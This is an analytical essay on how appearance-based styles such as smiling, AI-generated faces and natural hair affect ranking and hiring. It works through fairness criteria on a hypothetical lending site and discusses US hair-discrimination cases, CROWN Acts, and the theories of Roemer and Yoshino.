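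If AI makes some faces much more attractive, people who keep their real photos could look worse by comparison. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 US adults to judge applicants for a customer service job. Each participant saw the same 12 real candidates, mixed with eight profiles whose photos were real, retouched or entirely AI-generated.

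| Photos on the eight other profiles | Those eight invited to interview | The same 12 real candidates invited |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 82.5% | 77.4% |
| Retouched | 82.7% | 78.2% |
| AI-generated | 84.8% | 72.5% |

Retouching, which smoothed and brightened the skin, made no detectable difference to anyone. Profiles with AI-generated faces were not significantly more likely to get an interview, though participants rated those candidates as slightly more hireable and trustworthy. But these profiles lowered the real candidates' chances by about five percentage points. If one group adopted such images more readily than another, the second group's chances could fall even if its members changed nothing.

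This is probably close to a worst case. The AI-generated faces didn't depict real people, and the researchers had picked especially attractive ones. Earlier raters had scored them at 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real faces. An app that has to keep its user recognisable can't change a face that much.

The gains might also differ by race. Alvero and colleagues collected faces from 27 image generators and scored them with three automated measures of attractiveness. The gain in score over photos of real people was 0.45 to 0.73 standardised units larger for generated White faces than for generated Black faces. If photo-editing apps have the same tendency, White users would gain more than Black users even if both groups used the apps equally. However, the study tested faces generated from written prompts, not edits of users' own pictures.

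Whether a style loses its value as it spreads depends on why people like it. If lenders just enjoy smiling faces, a smile stays pleasant however many borrowers smile. On Kiva, Athey and colleagues found no clear sign that smiling helped less where it was more common. But if employers take a polished headshot as a sign of effort, they learn little from it once anyone can produce one in a minute.

This may already have happened with cover letters. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments in which AI improved applicants' letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get the applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

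If a style stops affecting who is favoured, the part of the gap due to style disappears, even if one group still has the style more often. But employers may come to expect a polished headshot without rewarding it. The few people without one would then stand out, and they would probably include those who can't use the apps or don't want a machine to alter their face.

Charging for a signal can preserve its meaning. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment on a hiring platform where workers could pay to display a badge showing that they were available. Each time an employer saw a worker, the badge raised the worker's chance of an invitation by about 4.8%. Two years after the experiment, when the badge was available across the platform, workers who rented it were getting about 50% more invitations than those who didn't, though keener or better workers may have been more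 likely to rent it. A fee for a verified photo might preserve the photo's value as a signal, but the poorest users would be the least likely to pay it.

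## Which fairness criteria object to favouring a style?

Suppose a lending site has 100 female and 100 male borrowers. As in Kiva's data, 77 of the women and 33 of the men smile in their photos. The site promotes all the smiling borrowers, and no others, by showing their profiles first. Smiling didn't help predict repayment on Kiva, so suppose also that 95% of borrowers repay in every subgroup, female or male, smiling or not.

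Researchers have proposed many tests of whether a rule like this is fair. The site passes some and fails others, mostly because the tests compare different people. Better data wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because every result below stays the same even if only 63 of the women smile, which is possible given the errors in Kiva's labels.

### Comparing rates

In the formulas below, P is a share or probability, and the vertical bar means "among". R = 1 means the site promotes the borrower, and Y = 1 means the borrower would repay.

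The simplest test, demographic parity, requires the site to promote the same share of each group:

P(R = 1 | women) = P(R = 1 | men)

The site promotes 77% of women and 33% of men, so it fails.

Conditional parity compares only people with the same style:

P(R = 1 | women with style s) = P(R = 1 | men with style s)

The site promotes all smiling borrowers and no unsmiling ones, whatever their sex, so it passes. But any rule that depends only on smiles would pass, because it gives the same result to people with the same smile. In the same way, a rule that promoted only bearded borrowers would treat bearded women and bearded men alike. Passing therefore matters only if there is an independent reason to think a smile is a fair basis for promotion.

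A site that favours smiles can't pass both tests. If it promotes a share p of smiling borrowers and a share q of unsmiling ones, whatever their sex, then:

gap in promotion rates = (p − q) × (0.77 − 0.33)

This is zero only if p equals q, which means the site ignores smiles. To equalise the rates while still favouring smiles, the site would have to treat the same smile differently depending on the person's sex. For example, it could split its 110 places equally between women and men by promoting 55 of the 77 smiling women, all 33 smiling men and 22 of the unsmiling men. Then 22 smiling women would lose their places to unsmiling men.

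Equality of opportunity compares only qualified people, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, explain. Here, those are the borrowers who would repay:

P(R = 1 | women with Y = 1) = P(R = 1 | men with Y = 1)

Of the 95 women who would repay, about 73 smile, and of the 95 men who would repay, about 31 do. The site again promotes 77% of the women and 33% of the men, so it fails this criterion. It also fails a stricter version called equalized odds, which requires equal rates among those who wouldn't repay as well. Both results depend on smiling being a poor guide to repayment. If all smiling borrowers repaid and no others did, the site would promote everyone who would repay and nobody else, and it would pass.

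A lender might care more about whether promotion means the same thing for both sexes:

P(Y = 1 | promoted women) = P(Y = 1 | promoted men)

Both figures are 95%, so the site passes. It also passes a related test called calibration, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, define as equal outcomes for the two groups at each value of the prediction. Here, that means repayment rates must also match among unpromoted borrowers. But passing is weak evidence of fairness when everyone is equally likely to repay, because a site that promoted all 100 women and ten men chosen at random would also pass.

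These tests can conflict unavoidably. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) cites a proof that an imperfect predictor can't satisfy both equalized odds and calibration unless the groups have the same underlying rate of good outcomes. In this example the rates are the same, so the site doesn't have to fail either test. If it chose its 110 borrowers by lottery, it would promote 55 of each sex on average and pass every test so far, and 95% would still repay. The site would lose only any extra funding that the smiles attract.

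### Treating similar people alike

Dwork and colleagues proposed comparing individuals instead of groups, on the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Wang and colleagues give the condition as:

D(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)) ≤ L × D′(xᵢ, xⱼ)

D′ measures how different two borrowers are, and D measures how differently the site treats them. L is a fixed number that sets how much a given difference between borrowers can justify treating them differently.

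If similarity means having the same chance of repaying, all 200 borrowers are alike. D′ is zero for every pair, so the site must give everyone the same chance of promotion. It gives smiling borrowers a 100% chance and the others none, so it fails the test for any value of L. An unsmiling woman has the same complaint as an unsmiling man, because the test doesn't take sex into account.

The site's operators might reply that their job is to get loans funded, so two profiles should count as similar if they appeal similarly to lenders. In the experiments with generated faces, participants chose a smiling profile over an otherwise identical unsmiling one 57% of the time. If we treat 57% and 43% as the two profiles' appeal and set L to 1, their chances of promotion may differ by at most 14 percentage points, so promoting everyone who smiles and nobody else would still fail the criterion.

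Promoting 57% of smiling borrowers and 43% of the others would pass. The gap between women and men would then be 0.14 × 0.44, or about 6 percentage points instead of 44. The test limits the gap here even though it ignores groups, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can widen gaps in other cases, and that choosing a measure of similarity often requires expert judgement.

### Would the decision change if the person's sex did?

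Promotion rates don't show why more women smile. Kusner and colleagues proposed a test that takes causes into account in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). As *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) summarises the idea, a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Adapted from *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the formula is:

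P(R = 1 if sex were a | x, a) = P(R = 1 if sex were a′ | x, a)

Here a is the person's actual sex, a′ is the other sex, and x is everything else on record about them.

To apply the test, an analyst draws a causal diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it influences. For a man who isn't smiling, the analyst uses his record to infer his background characteristics, such as how readily he smiles. The analyst then changes his sex in the model, keeps those characteristics fixed and recalculates everything that sex influences. The site fails the test if sex influences smiling, perhaps through social expectations, because some unsmiling men would then have smiled, and been promoted, had they been women.

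*Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) makes clear that the analyst holds fixed only what the protected trait does not influence, so a smile that depends on sex has to change with it. Some summaries blur this point. Wang and colleagues, for example, write that the decision should stay the same "provided all other attributes remain constant". If the smile remained constant, changing the man's sex would make no difference and the site would pass.

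Wang and colleagues also describe an Unfairness Score, the share of people whose outcome would change. We can't determine this share from the data. If every man who smiles would also have smiled as a woman, the outcome would change for 44 of the 100 men. If whether a man smiles is unrelated to whether he would have smiled as a woman, it would change for 59. Both assumptions fit the observed figures of 77 and 33, and the site fails under both.

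The same figures could also arise if sex had no influence on smiling. Suppose each town has one photographer, who determines whether borrowers smile. One town has 77 female and 33 male borrowers, and its photographer gets everyone to smile. The other has 23 female and 67 male borrowers, and nobody there smiles. If sex doesn't affect where people live, an unsmiling man in the second town would have been an unsmiling woman had he been born female. The site would be counterfactually fair, even though it promotes 77% of women and 33% of men.

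### Deciding which influences are acceptable

Under counterfactual fairness, every influence of sex on a decision is unfair. Kilbertus and colleagues let the analyst make exceptions, which they illustrate with a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report, the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. An analyst who thinks applicants' choice of department is a fair explanation can declare it a *resolving variable*, one that sex influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory.

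A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if a chain of arrows runs from sex to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. On the lending site, the chain runs from sex to the smile to promotion, so the site passes if the analyst declares the smile a resolving variable and fails otherwise.

Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because it treats every route from sex to the decision as suspect until someone justifies it. From what they call the benevolent viewpoint, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a feature that the analyst has labelled a proxy. A rule is then free of proxy discrimination if:

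P(R = 1 | do(smile)) = P(R = 1 | do(no smile))

"Do" means imposing the feature from outside, as when an experimenter edits a smile into a photo. On this site, that edit would raise an unsmiling borrower's chance of promotion from zero to 100%, so the site fails the criterion if the smile is a proxy.

| What the analyst decides about the smile | Sceptic's viewpoint | Benevolent viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
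| It is a legitimate influence | Passes | Passes |
| It is a proxy | Fails | Fails |
| No decision | Fails | Passes |

The site, the borrowers and the causal diagram are the same in all six cells. Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that recorded data alone can't always show whether the most accurate predictor has unresolved discrimination, because different causal diagrams can produce identical data, as in the two towns.

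An analyst therefore needs to justify calling a feature a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues count any feature that the trait influences as a proxy, though they have strongly correlated ones in mind. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) has a stricter condition, which is that using the proxy should have almost the same impact as using the trait itself. A smile falls well short of this, since guessing sex from smiles would be right only 72% of the time.

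The grounds for calling the smile legitimate are also limited. It doesn't identify safer borrowers, so the main argument for it is that lenders like it. The causal diagram can't show whether that is a good enough reason, because that is a moral question.

If a site does treat the smile as a proxy, deleting it from the ranking software may not remove its influence. Suppose the software also uses a rating of how trustworthy each face looks, and smiling raises that rating:

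rating = β × smile + everything else

score = λ₁ × smile + λ₂ × rating

Imposing a smile changes the score by λ₁ + λ₂β, where λ₁ is the smile's direct effect and λ₂β is its effect through the trustworthiness rating. Kilbertus and colleagues remove this influence by setting λ₁ to −λ₂β. In the experiments, a smile raised predicted trustworthiness by about one standard deviation. If the site awards one point per standard deviation, it has to subtract a point from everyone who smiles to cancel the effect. Removing the smile as an input would only set λ₁ to zero, and smiling borrowers would keep the extra point they get through the rating.

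Path-specific fairness also requires the analyst to judge whether each route from the trait to the decision counts. If only the direct route counts, the analyst changes the borrower's sex while holding the smile fixed. The decision never changes, so the site passes. If the route through the smile counts too, the effect of sex on the decision is 44 percentage points.

The analyst could also divide that route. If, for example, 20 of the 44 points arose because photographers ask women more often than men to smile, and the other 24 because women smile more without prompting, someone who objects only to the photographers' behaviour would count only the 20 points as unfair.

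Kilbertus and colleagues consider judging every route tedious in practice. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) points out the deeper difficulty that these methods start from an assumed causal diagram. If the diagram leaves out the photographers, nobody can decide whether their influence is fair.

### When a feature is part of what defines the group

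All of these causal tests treat sex or race as separate from its effects, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue is often a mistake. They reject modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one arrow in a causal diagram without changing the other arrows or the meaning of anything in the diagram.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. A causal diagram might show an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass. An individual Catholic can skip Mass and remain a Catholic. But if Catholics in general went to a synagogue on Saturdays and no longer believed in the resurrection, the word "Catholic" would refer to a different religion. So it makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism has apart from these beliefs and practices. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that the beliefs and practices *constitute* the religion, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule,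 which would no longer be water without one of its hydrogen atoms.

They make the same argument about sex and the Berkeley admissions. People see maths as a male subject, and on their account this is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, rather than a separate effect of sex. They also argue that these social meanings explain why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people for having attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps cruel. But this would not be the same wrong as sex discrimination unless society also steered people with attached earlobes away from certain subjects and treated them as a lesser type.

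*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) calls discrimination a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action. On this view, no causal test can detect discrimination without an account of what the group is and a moral theory of how people should treat its members.

Natural hair illustrates both arguments, though neither depends on it. In Koval and Rosette's experiments, recruiters rated the same Black woman as less professional with natural hair than with straight hair. An analyst could say that race affects the rating through hair and then declare hair a legitimate matter of grooming. On the constitutive view, the recruiters' reaction to her hair is not separate from her race. Natural hair has its social meaning because people associate it with Black people, and part of being Black in the United States is that others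 may see one's hair as unprofessional. Penalising the hair is then a way of penalising race, even if the recruiter would have hired the same woman with straight hair.

The argument is weaker for smiles. People expect women to smile more than men, but smiling men are common, and a smile probably doesn't make people think of women the way an afro makes them think of Black people.

If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, we can still divide a gap between groups into a direct part and a style part, but the division matters less morally. For example, we couldn't dismiss the style part as unrelated to race when the style is natural hair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't claim that every decision that acts on sex or race is wrong. Showing that would need a separate moral argument.

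### Replies to the constitutive view

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that good experiments only need to change a signal of race, not race itself. For example, researchers send employers résumés that differ only in the name. The results reveal discrimination because employers treat the name as a signal of race, and this holds even if race is a social construct. Weinberger accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race involves sociological and moral questions as well as causal ones.

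This is a convincing defence of experiments with names, but it helps less with hair. The recruiters could presumably see that the candidate was Black in both photos, so they learned nothing new about her race from her hair. The defence also doesn't cover lenders who like a smile for its own sake rather than as a signal of sex. Weinberger treats cases such as redlining, where decisions rest on indirect proxies, as more complicated and sets them aside.

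Other researchers study the effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference. They note that its proponents commonly equate the effect with discrimination, so these proponents' studies could support or discredit claims in court. This approach would miss the penalty for natural hair in Koval and Rosette's experiment, because the candidate's perceived race was presumably the same in both photos.

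Weinberger also discusses a proposal by Sen and Wasow to treat race as a bundle of components, some of which an experimenter can change. The penalty for natural hair is then an effect of race if hair belongs in the bundle, and otherwise an effect of something associated with race. The proposal makes the disagreement easier to see, but researchers still have to decide what belongs in the bundle.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) tries to do without modularity altogether by using backtracking counterfactuals. The usual method is to change a person's sex while keeping their past the same. With a backtracking counterfactual, we instead keep the causal laws fixed and ask what earlier circumstances could have led to a different present. For an unsmiling man, we could ask what would have led the site to promote him, without imagining him as a woman. The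 answer might be a friendlier photographer. For a Black woman with natural hair, it might be years of chemical straightening. This approach can at least show how much more people would have to do to meet one preference than another.

The constitutive view is most damaging to tests that imagine changing a person's sex or race. It does not affect the simple comparison of promotion rates, because counting 77 women and 33 men does not require deciding what sex would be without its social meaning.

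### Measuring and capping proxy strength

Some recent proposals measure how strongly a feature stands in for a protected trait, which may be easier to agree on than whether the feature is legitimate. Sharma flags a feature as a proxy if any one of its values reveals too much about group membership. To apply the same standard to groups of different sizes, the test flags a value when the group's share of the people who have it reaches:

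T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all users, and B is the minimum ratio of the value's frequency inside the group to its frequency outside. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of all users, but 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would miss most proxies for the smaller group, because a value would have to be about 614 times as common inside the group as outside to reach it.

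On the example site, the absence of a smile reveals more about a person's gender than a smile does, as it is 2.9 times as common among men as among women. The test therefore flags the smile only if the site sets B at 2.9 or lower. Sharma leaves the choice of B to the organisation and suggests using, as reference points, features that experts already consider acceptable.

For features that fail, Sharma proposes weakening the link with the trait instead of dropping the feature. Software learns a correction from a person's other data and adds it to the feature, with a penalty that discourages large corrections. For example, it might lower smile scores for people in mostly female trades. This could narrow the gap, but two people with equally broad smiles would get different scores, so the site would no longer treat people with the same style alike.

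Sonna and Grastien use a stricter definition, under which a feature is a proxy only if, in some context, it lets us infer the trait with certainty. Many women don't smile and many men do, so smiling would count only if, combined with other facts, it established the person's gender. A merely statistical link, like the one on this site, would not meet this definition, however much it affected promotion rates.

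Both tests check what a feature reveals, whether or not decisions depend on it. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes a measure, total proxy power, that also accounts for that dependence. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input's correlation with the trait by the input's importance for explaining the outcome, then sums the products. The correlation between sex and smiling on the example site is 0.44, but smiling explains none of the variation in repayment, so its proxy power for predicting repayment is zero.

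The site could still be at fault, because Fagan would also remove any proxy that can be dropped without losing accuracy. A site that says it promotes reliable borrowers would have to stop using smiles. If its stated goal is instead to increase lending, smiles might help, and a critic would have to find a rule that works as well with less proxy power. The verdict therefore depends on the site's goal, and Fagan acknowledges that organisations often leave their goals vague or unstated.

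Fagan also suggests that lawmakers could cap proxy power. One way to measure it is to fit a model without race, add race, and see how much more of the variation in the outcome the model explains. Under Fagan's illustrative cap of 5 percentage points, a model whose explained variation rose by 4 points when race was added would be preferable to one where it rose by 6. Differences between models below the cap wouldn't count, because measuring them precisely would cost too much. The right cap could vary by industry and over time.

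This way of measuring proxy power has a serious flaw: it gives the best score to a model whose inputs reveal race perfectly, because adding race to that model explains nothing more. The increase from adding race measures how much useful information about race the inputs lack, but a cap should limit how much they contain. Fagan does warn that the measure isn't suitable in every context. Ceccon and colleagues avoid the problem by predicting the trait from the inputs. Their measure would be 72% for the smile and 100% for a perfect proxy.

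### Which gap should a platform narrow?

A platform also has to choose between reducing inequality among all its users and reducing the gap between groups. In the simulation by Athey and colleagues, style advice reduced overall inequality more, while guaranteed visibility for men reduced the gap between the sexes more. The example site shows how much these two kinds of inequality can differ. The Gini coefficient here counts promotion as 1 and no promotion as 0.

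| Whom the site promotes | Women | Men | Gap between the sexes | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who smiles | 77 | 33 | 44 points | 0.45 |
| 55 women and 55 men chosen by lottery | 55 | 55 | None | 0.45 |
| Everyone who smiles and the other 23 women | 100 | 33 | 67 points | 0.34 |

The lottery removes the gap between the sexes but still leaves 110 people with a promotion and 90 without one. Promoting the unsmiling women as well reduces overall inequality but makes the gap between the sexes much wider.

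Wang and colleagues describe another criterion, based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, which aims to help whoever does worst. It identifies the worst-off group from the decisions themselves instead of from a list of protected traits. On the example site, this group is the 90 people who don't smile, 23 of whom are women.

The right measure depends on why ranking by smiles is wrong. If it is wrong because it holds people back for something unrelated to repayment, an unsmiling woman has as strong a complaint as an unsmiling man, and overall inequality is the better measure. If it is wrong because it adds to the disadvantage of a group that already does badly elsewhere, the gap between groups matters more, but we then need to know which group that is.

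Men raise money more slowly than women on Kiva, but that doesn't mean they are disadvantaged in credit markets generally. Athey and colleagues suggest that lenders may favour women partly to counteract discrimination in ordinary business lending. If so, closing the gap on Kiva could leave women worse off overall. For example, suppose women in a town borrow on average $300 less than men from banks and $100 more through Kiva. Closing the Kiva gap would increase their total shortfall from $200 to $300.

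This is a reason for caution, but the evidence for it is weak. Athey and colleagues did not test lenders' motives, and they mention another possible motive, that women tend to use microfinance loans effectively. Most Kiva borrowers also already have their money when the campaign begins, so faster funding helps women get credit mainly if the local organisations respond by lending to more women.

Even if lenders want to help women, that would justify favouring women, not favouring people who smile. The example site promotes 33 smiling men ahead of 23 unsmiling women, and there is no reason to think that the women banks treat worst are the ones who smile most. A platform that wanted to preserve lenders' support for women could still advise everyone to smile, because women would keep most of their lead.

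## Does it matter that the person could change the feature?

A man who loses funding because he isn't smiling in his photo can take a new photo the same day, but he can do nothing if he loses funding because he is a man. Many people, including many American judges, think this difference decides whether he has a complaint.

The argument that changeability matters combines two ideas. The first is that people are responsible for their choices, so someone who could easily have met a preference but didn't has less to complain about than someone who never could. The second is that a preference anyone can meet excludes nobody. For example, if lenders favour borrowers who smile, both women and men can smile.

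This argument has some force on Kiva, where an unsmiling man could get the benefit of a smile by posting a new photo. But he would have to know that lenders prefer smiles, and Kiva's lenders have never published their preferences. A loan officer may also have taken the picture.

The argument also leaves out the reason for the preference. If a lender funded only people wearing green, almost anyone could meet the rule, but it would still be a bad way to choose borrowers. Being able to avoid a penalty makes the harm smaller but doesn't justify the penalty.

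### Cornrows at American Airlines

Renee Rogers, a Black woman who wore cornrows, worked with passengers as an airport operations agent for American Airlines. The airline barred employees in certain jobs from wearing all-braided hairstyles. Rogers sued under several laws, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination. In *Rogers v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed nearly all of her case before trial.

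The judge rejected her claim of sex discrimination because the policy applied to women and men alike. He added that employers may ban a style for both sexes even if one sex wears it more often. He reasoned that such a ban has little effect on job opportunities and doesn't concern an immutable characteristic, meaning one a person can't change. The same reasoning would seem to protect an employer who favoured smiling applicants.

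Rogers also argued that cornrows were part of the cultural and historical essence of Black American women. The judge replied that braids come from "artifice", not natural hair growth. He held that an employer may object to an "easily changed characteristic" even if people associate it with a particular race. He thought a ban on afros might be different, because an afro is a natural style. He also noted that Rogers hadn't claimed that the people who wore all-braided hair were mostly Black, and that she first wore hers to work soon after a white actress popularised the style in the film *10*.

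The airline let her keep the braids if she pulled them into a bun and wrapped a hairpiece around it at work. She said the hairpiece gave her severe headaches. The judge wrote that "a larger hairpiece would seem in order" and that the policy would be lawful even if every hairpiece hurt. He cited a case in which another court had upheld a ban on beards even though a skin disease made it hard for some Black men to comply. So a feature could count as easy to change even when changing it was painful.

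One claim survived, that the airline had enforced the policy against Rogers because she was Black while letting others break it.

According to *Intersectional Bias and the Courts*, the court was wrong to consider race and sex separately, when Rogers had said that the policy harmed her as a Black woman. Separate comparisons can hide most of an effect. Suppose half of a company's workers are women, 12% of each sex are Black, and only Black women wear braids, 40% of them. A ban on braids would affect 40% of Black women, but only 20% of Black workers and about 5% of women.

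### Dreadlocks in an Alabama call centre

The dispute in the Eleventh Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2017) began in May 2010, when Chastity Jones applied for a job at a claims-processing company in Mobile, Alabama. She would have spoken to customers only by phone. Jones, who is Black, came to the interview in a business suit, with her hair in short dreadlocks, and the company offered her the job. The human resources manager then told her that the company couldn't hire her with dreadlocks because "they tend to get messy, although I'm not saying yours are". Jones refused to cut them, and the company withdrew its offer. Its written policy ruled out "excessive hairstyles" but did not mention dreadlocks.

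The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, sued on her behalf. A trial court dismissed the case, and a panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, upheld the dismissal in 2016. The panel ruled that Title VII protects Black people's hair texture, which is immutable, but not their hairstyles, which they choose. In December 2017, a majority of the court's judges voted against rehearing the case. The case ended before either side could gather evidence, so nobody found out how the company treated white applicants with unusual hair.

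Judge Jordan, who defended the ruling, argued that an afro is immutable even though people can restyle it, because restyling only masks the hair's natural state, which will eventually return. Dreadlocks didn't qualify because the EEOC had described them as a style that suits Black hair, not as the way it naturally grows.

Taken literally, Jordan's test would make an unsmiling face immutable, because every face returns to rest after a smile. He could reply that a resting face isn't characteristic of either sex. But then the test depends largely on the link between the feature and the group, as well as on whether the person can change the feature.

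Judge Martin, joined by two colleagues, called the distinction between mutable and immutable racial traits illusory. She pointed out that modern medicine can change even skin colour. She also relied on *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, a 1989 Supreme Court case about an accounting firm that denied Ann Hopkins a partnership. One partner had told Hopkins to walk, talk and dress more femininely, wear make-up and jewellery, and have her hair styled. Hopkins could have done all of this, but in Martin's reading the Court still held that the firm had discriminated against her because of her sex. Martin argued that when an employer says it rejected someone for a feature that marks her as Black, race probably played a part, whether or not she could have changed the feature.

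Jordan read *Price Waterhouse* more narrowly. The partners had made clear that they disliked Hopkins's manner because she was a woman, so their remarks were evidence of sex discrimination. The ban on dreadlocks, by contrast, applied to every race. Disparate-impact cases concern the unequal effects of a neutral rule. If the complaint was that Black people wear dreadlocks more often, he wrote, it belonged in a case of that kind, but the EEOC had chosen not to bring one.

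If an employer told only women to smile, the facts would be close to those of *Price Waterhouse*. An employer who told everyone to smile would be safer under Jordan's reasoning, and probably under Martin's too, because a smile is a much weaker marker of sex than dreadlocks are of race.

Legal scholars also disagree about the ruling. Richard Thompson Ford, a law professor at Stanford, endorsed it, writing that if dreadlocks are more like a fashion choice than part of racial identity, banning them is no different from banning purple hair. In a reply carried by Stanford Law School, another writer objected that nobody can separate hair texture from hairstyle, because it is unclear whether "natural" texture means combed, washed or conditioned hair.

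### State laws on hair

Many states have since rejected the courts' distinction. California passed the first CROWN Act (Creating a Respectful and Open World for Natural Hair) in 2019. Pennsylvania's version, which took effect on January 24, 2026, is typical. The National Law Review reports that it widened the state's definition of race to include hair texture and protective hairstyles, while letting employers keep legitimate safety standards. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs CROWN Act into Law* describes the protected styles as those tied to racial and cultural identity. A worker in Pennsylvania therefore doesn't have to show that she couldn't change her hair.

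The Economic Policy Institute's *Thirty states have passed a version of the CROWN Act*, updated in 2026, includes Arizona and Kentucky, where governors issued executive orders. The other 28 states passed statutes, though Missouri's covers only schools. Members of Congress introduced a federal version in February 2025, but neither chamber had voted on it when the institute published its count.

The institute calculates that 38.7% of Black women workers live in states without any such law. The share without protection at work must be higher, because the institute counts Missouri as covered. About 20% of the country's Black women workers live in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, which have no such state law and where the Eleventh Circuit's dreadlocks ruling binds the federal courts. Some cities in these states, such as Miami Beach, have their own rules.

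CROWN Acts protect hairstyles that people associate with a person's race, even if she could change her hair. This is close to a test of whether the style is a proxy, but it applies only to hair and only to race, so it doesn't cover smiles, sunglasses or the framing of a photo. The laws also mostly concern jobs, schools and housing, so they may not help a borrower or a holiday host.

### Comparing people with others of their own group

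The economist John Roemer accepts that people should answer for their effort, but points out that effort depends partly on circumstances they didn't choose. In one of his examples, a steelworker whose colleagues nearly all smoke will probably find it harder to quit than a professor whose colleagues don't. Roemer therefore compares people by where they rank among others in the same circumstances. A steelworker who smokes a typical amount for steelworkers is as responsible for his habit as a professor who smokes a typical amount for professors, even if the steelworker smokes far more.

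We can apply this to the earlier example of a site that promotes every borrower who smiles, 77 of its 100 women and 33 of its 100 men. We rank the borrowers within each sex from least to most ready to smile.

| Rank within own sex | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 23 | Not promoted | Not promoted |
| 24 to 67 | Promoted | Not promoted |
| 68 to 100 | Promoted | Promoted |

At 44 of the 100 ranks, the site promotes the woman but not the man, and at the other 56 it treats them alike. On Roemer's view, the men at those 44 ranks have a complaint even though each of them could have smiled, because they rank as high among men as the promoted women do among women.

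To give men and women who rank equally within their own sex the same treatment, the site would have to split its 110 places evenly between the sexes, as demographic parity requires. The 22 unsmiling men who came closest to smiling would then take the places of 22 smiling women. An employer who chose staff this way would be treating women and men differently for the same smile, which sex discrimination law generally forbids.

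Under the theory, none of the women who don't smile gets a place either, although 22 unsmiling men do, because not smiling is more unusual among women. If women smile partly because other people expect them to, the theory penalises those who resist that pressure. Rank within a group may measure conformity to the group's habits instead of effort.

Other circumstances matter besides sex. A man with facial paralysis would rank near the bottom of all men, so he should be compared only with others who have the same condition. Someone from a country where people rarely smile for photos could ask for the same treatment. Each new circumstance makes the groups smaller and leaves people responsible for less. Roemer lets each society decide which circumstances count, so people who disagree about whether smiling is a free choice can use his method and reach different answers.

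### The demand to tone down a group trait

For Roemer, the harm lies in the unequal outcome. Yoshino (2002), in *Covering*, argues that the demand to change can itself be a harm. He distinguishes three demands that society has made of gay people: to convert (become straight), to pass (hide being gay), and to cover (be openly gay but make it easy for others to ignore). A lesbian who has come out but doesn't hold her partner's hand in public may be covering. Yoshino takes the term from the sociologist Erving Goffman.

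A Black woman who gives up cornrows to succeed at work may be covering too. Her employer isn't asking her to stop being Black or to hide it. Title VII would protect her from an employer who rejected her for being Black, but under *Rogers* it doesn't protect her cornrows. Yoshino objects that judges who think this way accept only inability to comply as a defence against a demand to fit in. Nearly everyone can tone something down, so this defence is useless against a demand to cover.

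His argument shows why group gaps can miss harm. Suppose recruiters penalise natural hair and every Black woman responds by straightening hers. Hair would no longer differ between the groups, so it would add nothing to the gap. The recruiters would still have the same preference, and Black women would be spending time and money and risking their health to meet it.

A rule about behaviour can exclude people as effectively as a ban on their group. In 1993, the US military replaced its ban on gay people with "don't ask, don't tell", which let them serve if they kept quiet about their sexual orientation. Yoshino cites figures showing that the military discharged twice as many people for homosexuality in 1998 as in 1993.

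Women also face what Yoshino calls reverse covering, the demand to display a group trait more strongly. Hopkins's firm wanted her to be aggressive enough to make partner and also more feminine. When a site advises everyone to smile, an unsmiling woman may take this as one more request to behave as people expect women to, while an unsmiling man is less likely to take it that way.

Yoshino doesn't object to all pressure to fit in. Sharing a language and having manners are forms of assimilation, and he wants the law to act against only some of the demands he criticises. The objection he takes most seriously is that his approach encourages stereotypes. If people treat cornrows as the authentic style for Black women, they may accuse a Black woman who likes straight hair of hiding who she is. He replies that we can notice that a style is more common in a group without assuming that every member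 should want it.

*Uncovering Identity*, a review of Yoshino's later book on the subject, criticises him for neglecting wealth and social status. The criticism also applies to profile photos. The residents of Abidjan who prepared for a second photo were making their poverty less visible, but the law rarely prohibits discrimination against people for being poor.

### Is changeability the right test?

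Clarke (2015), in *Against Immutability*, argues that whether people can change a trait is a poor guide to whether the law should protect it. The law lets employers choose staff for their intelligence, which some people consider innate, but not for their religion, which people can change. Courts that use this test also tend to blame people for the traits they can change.

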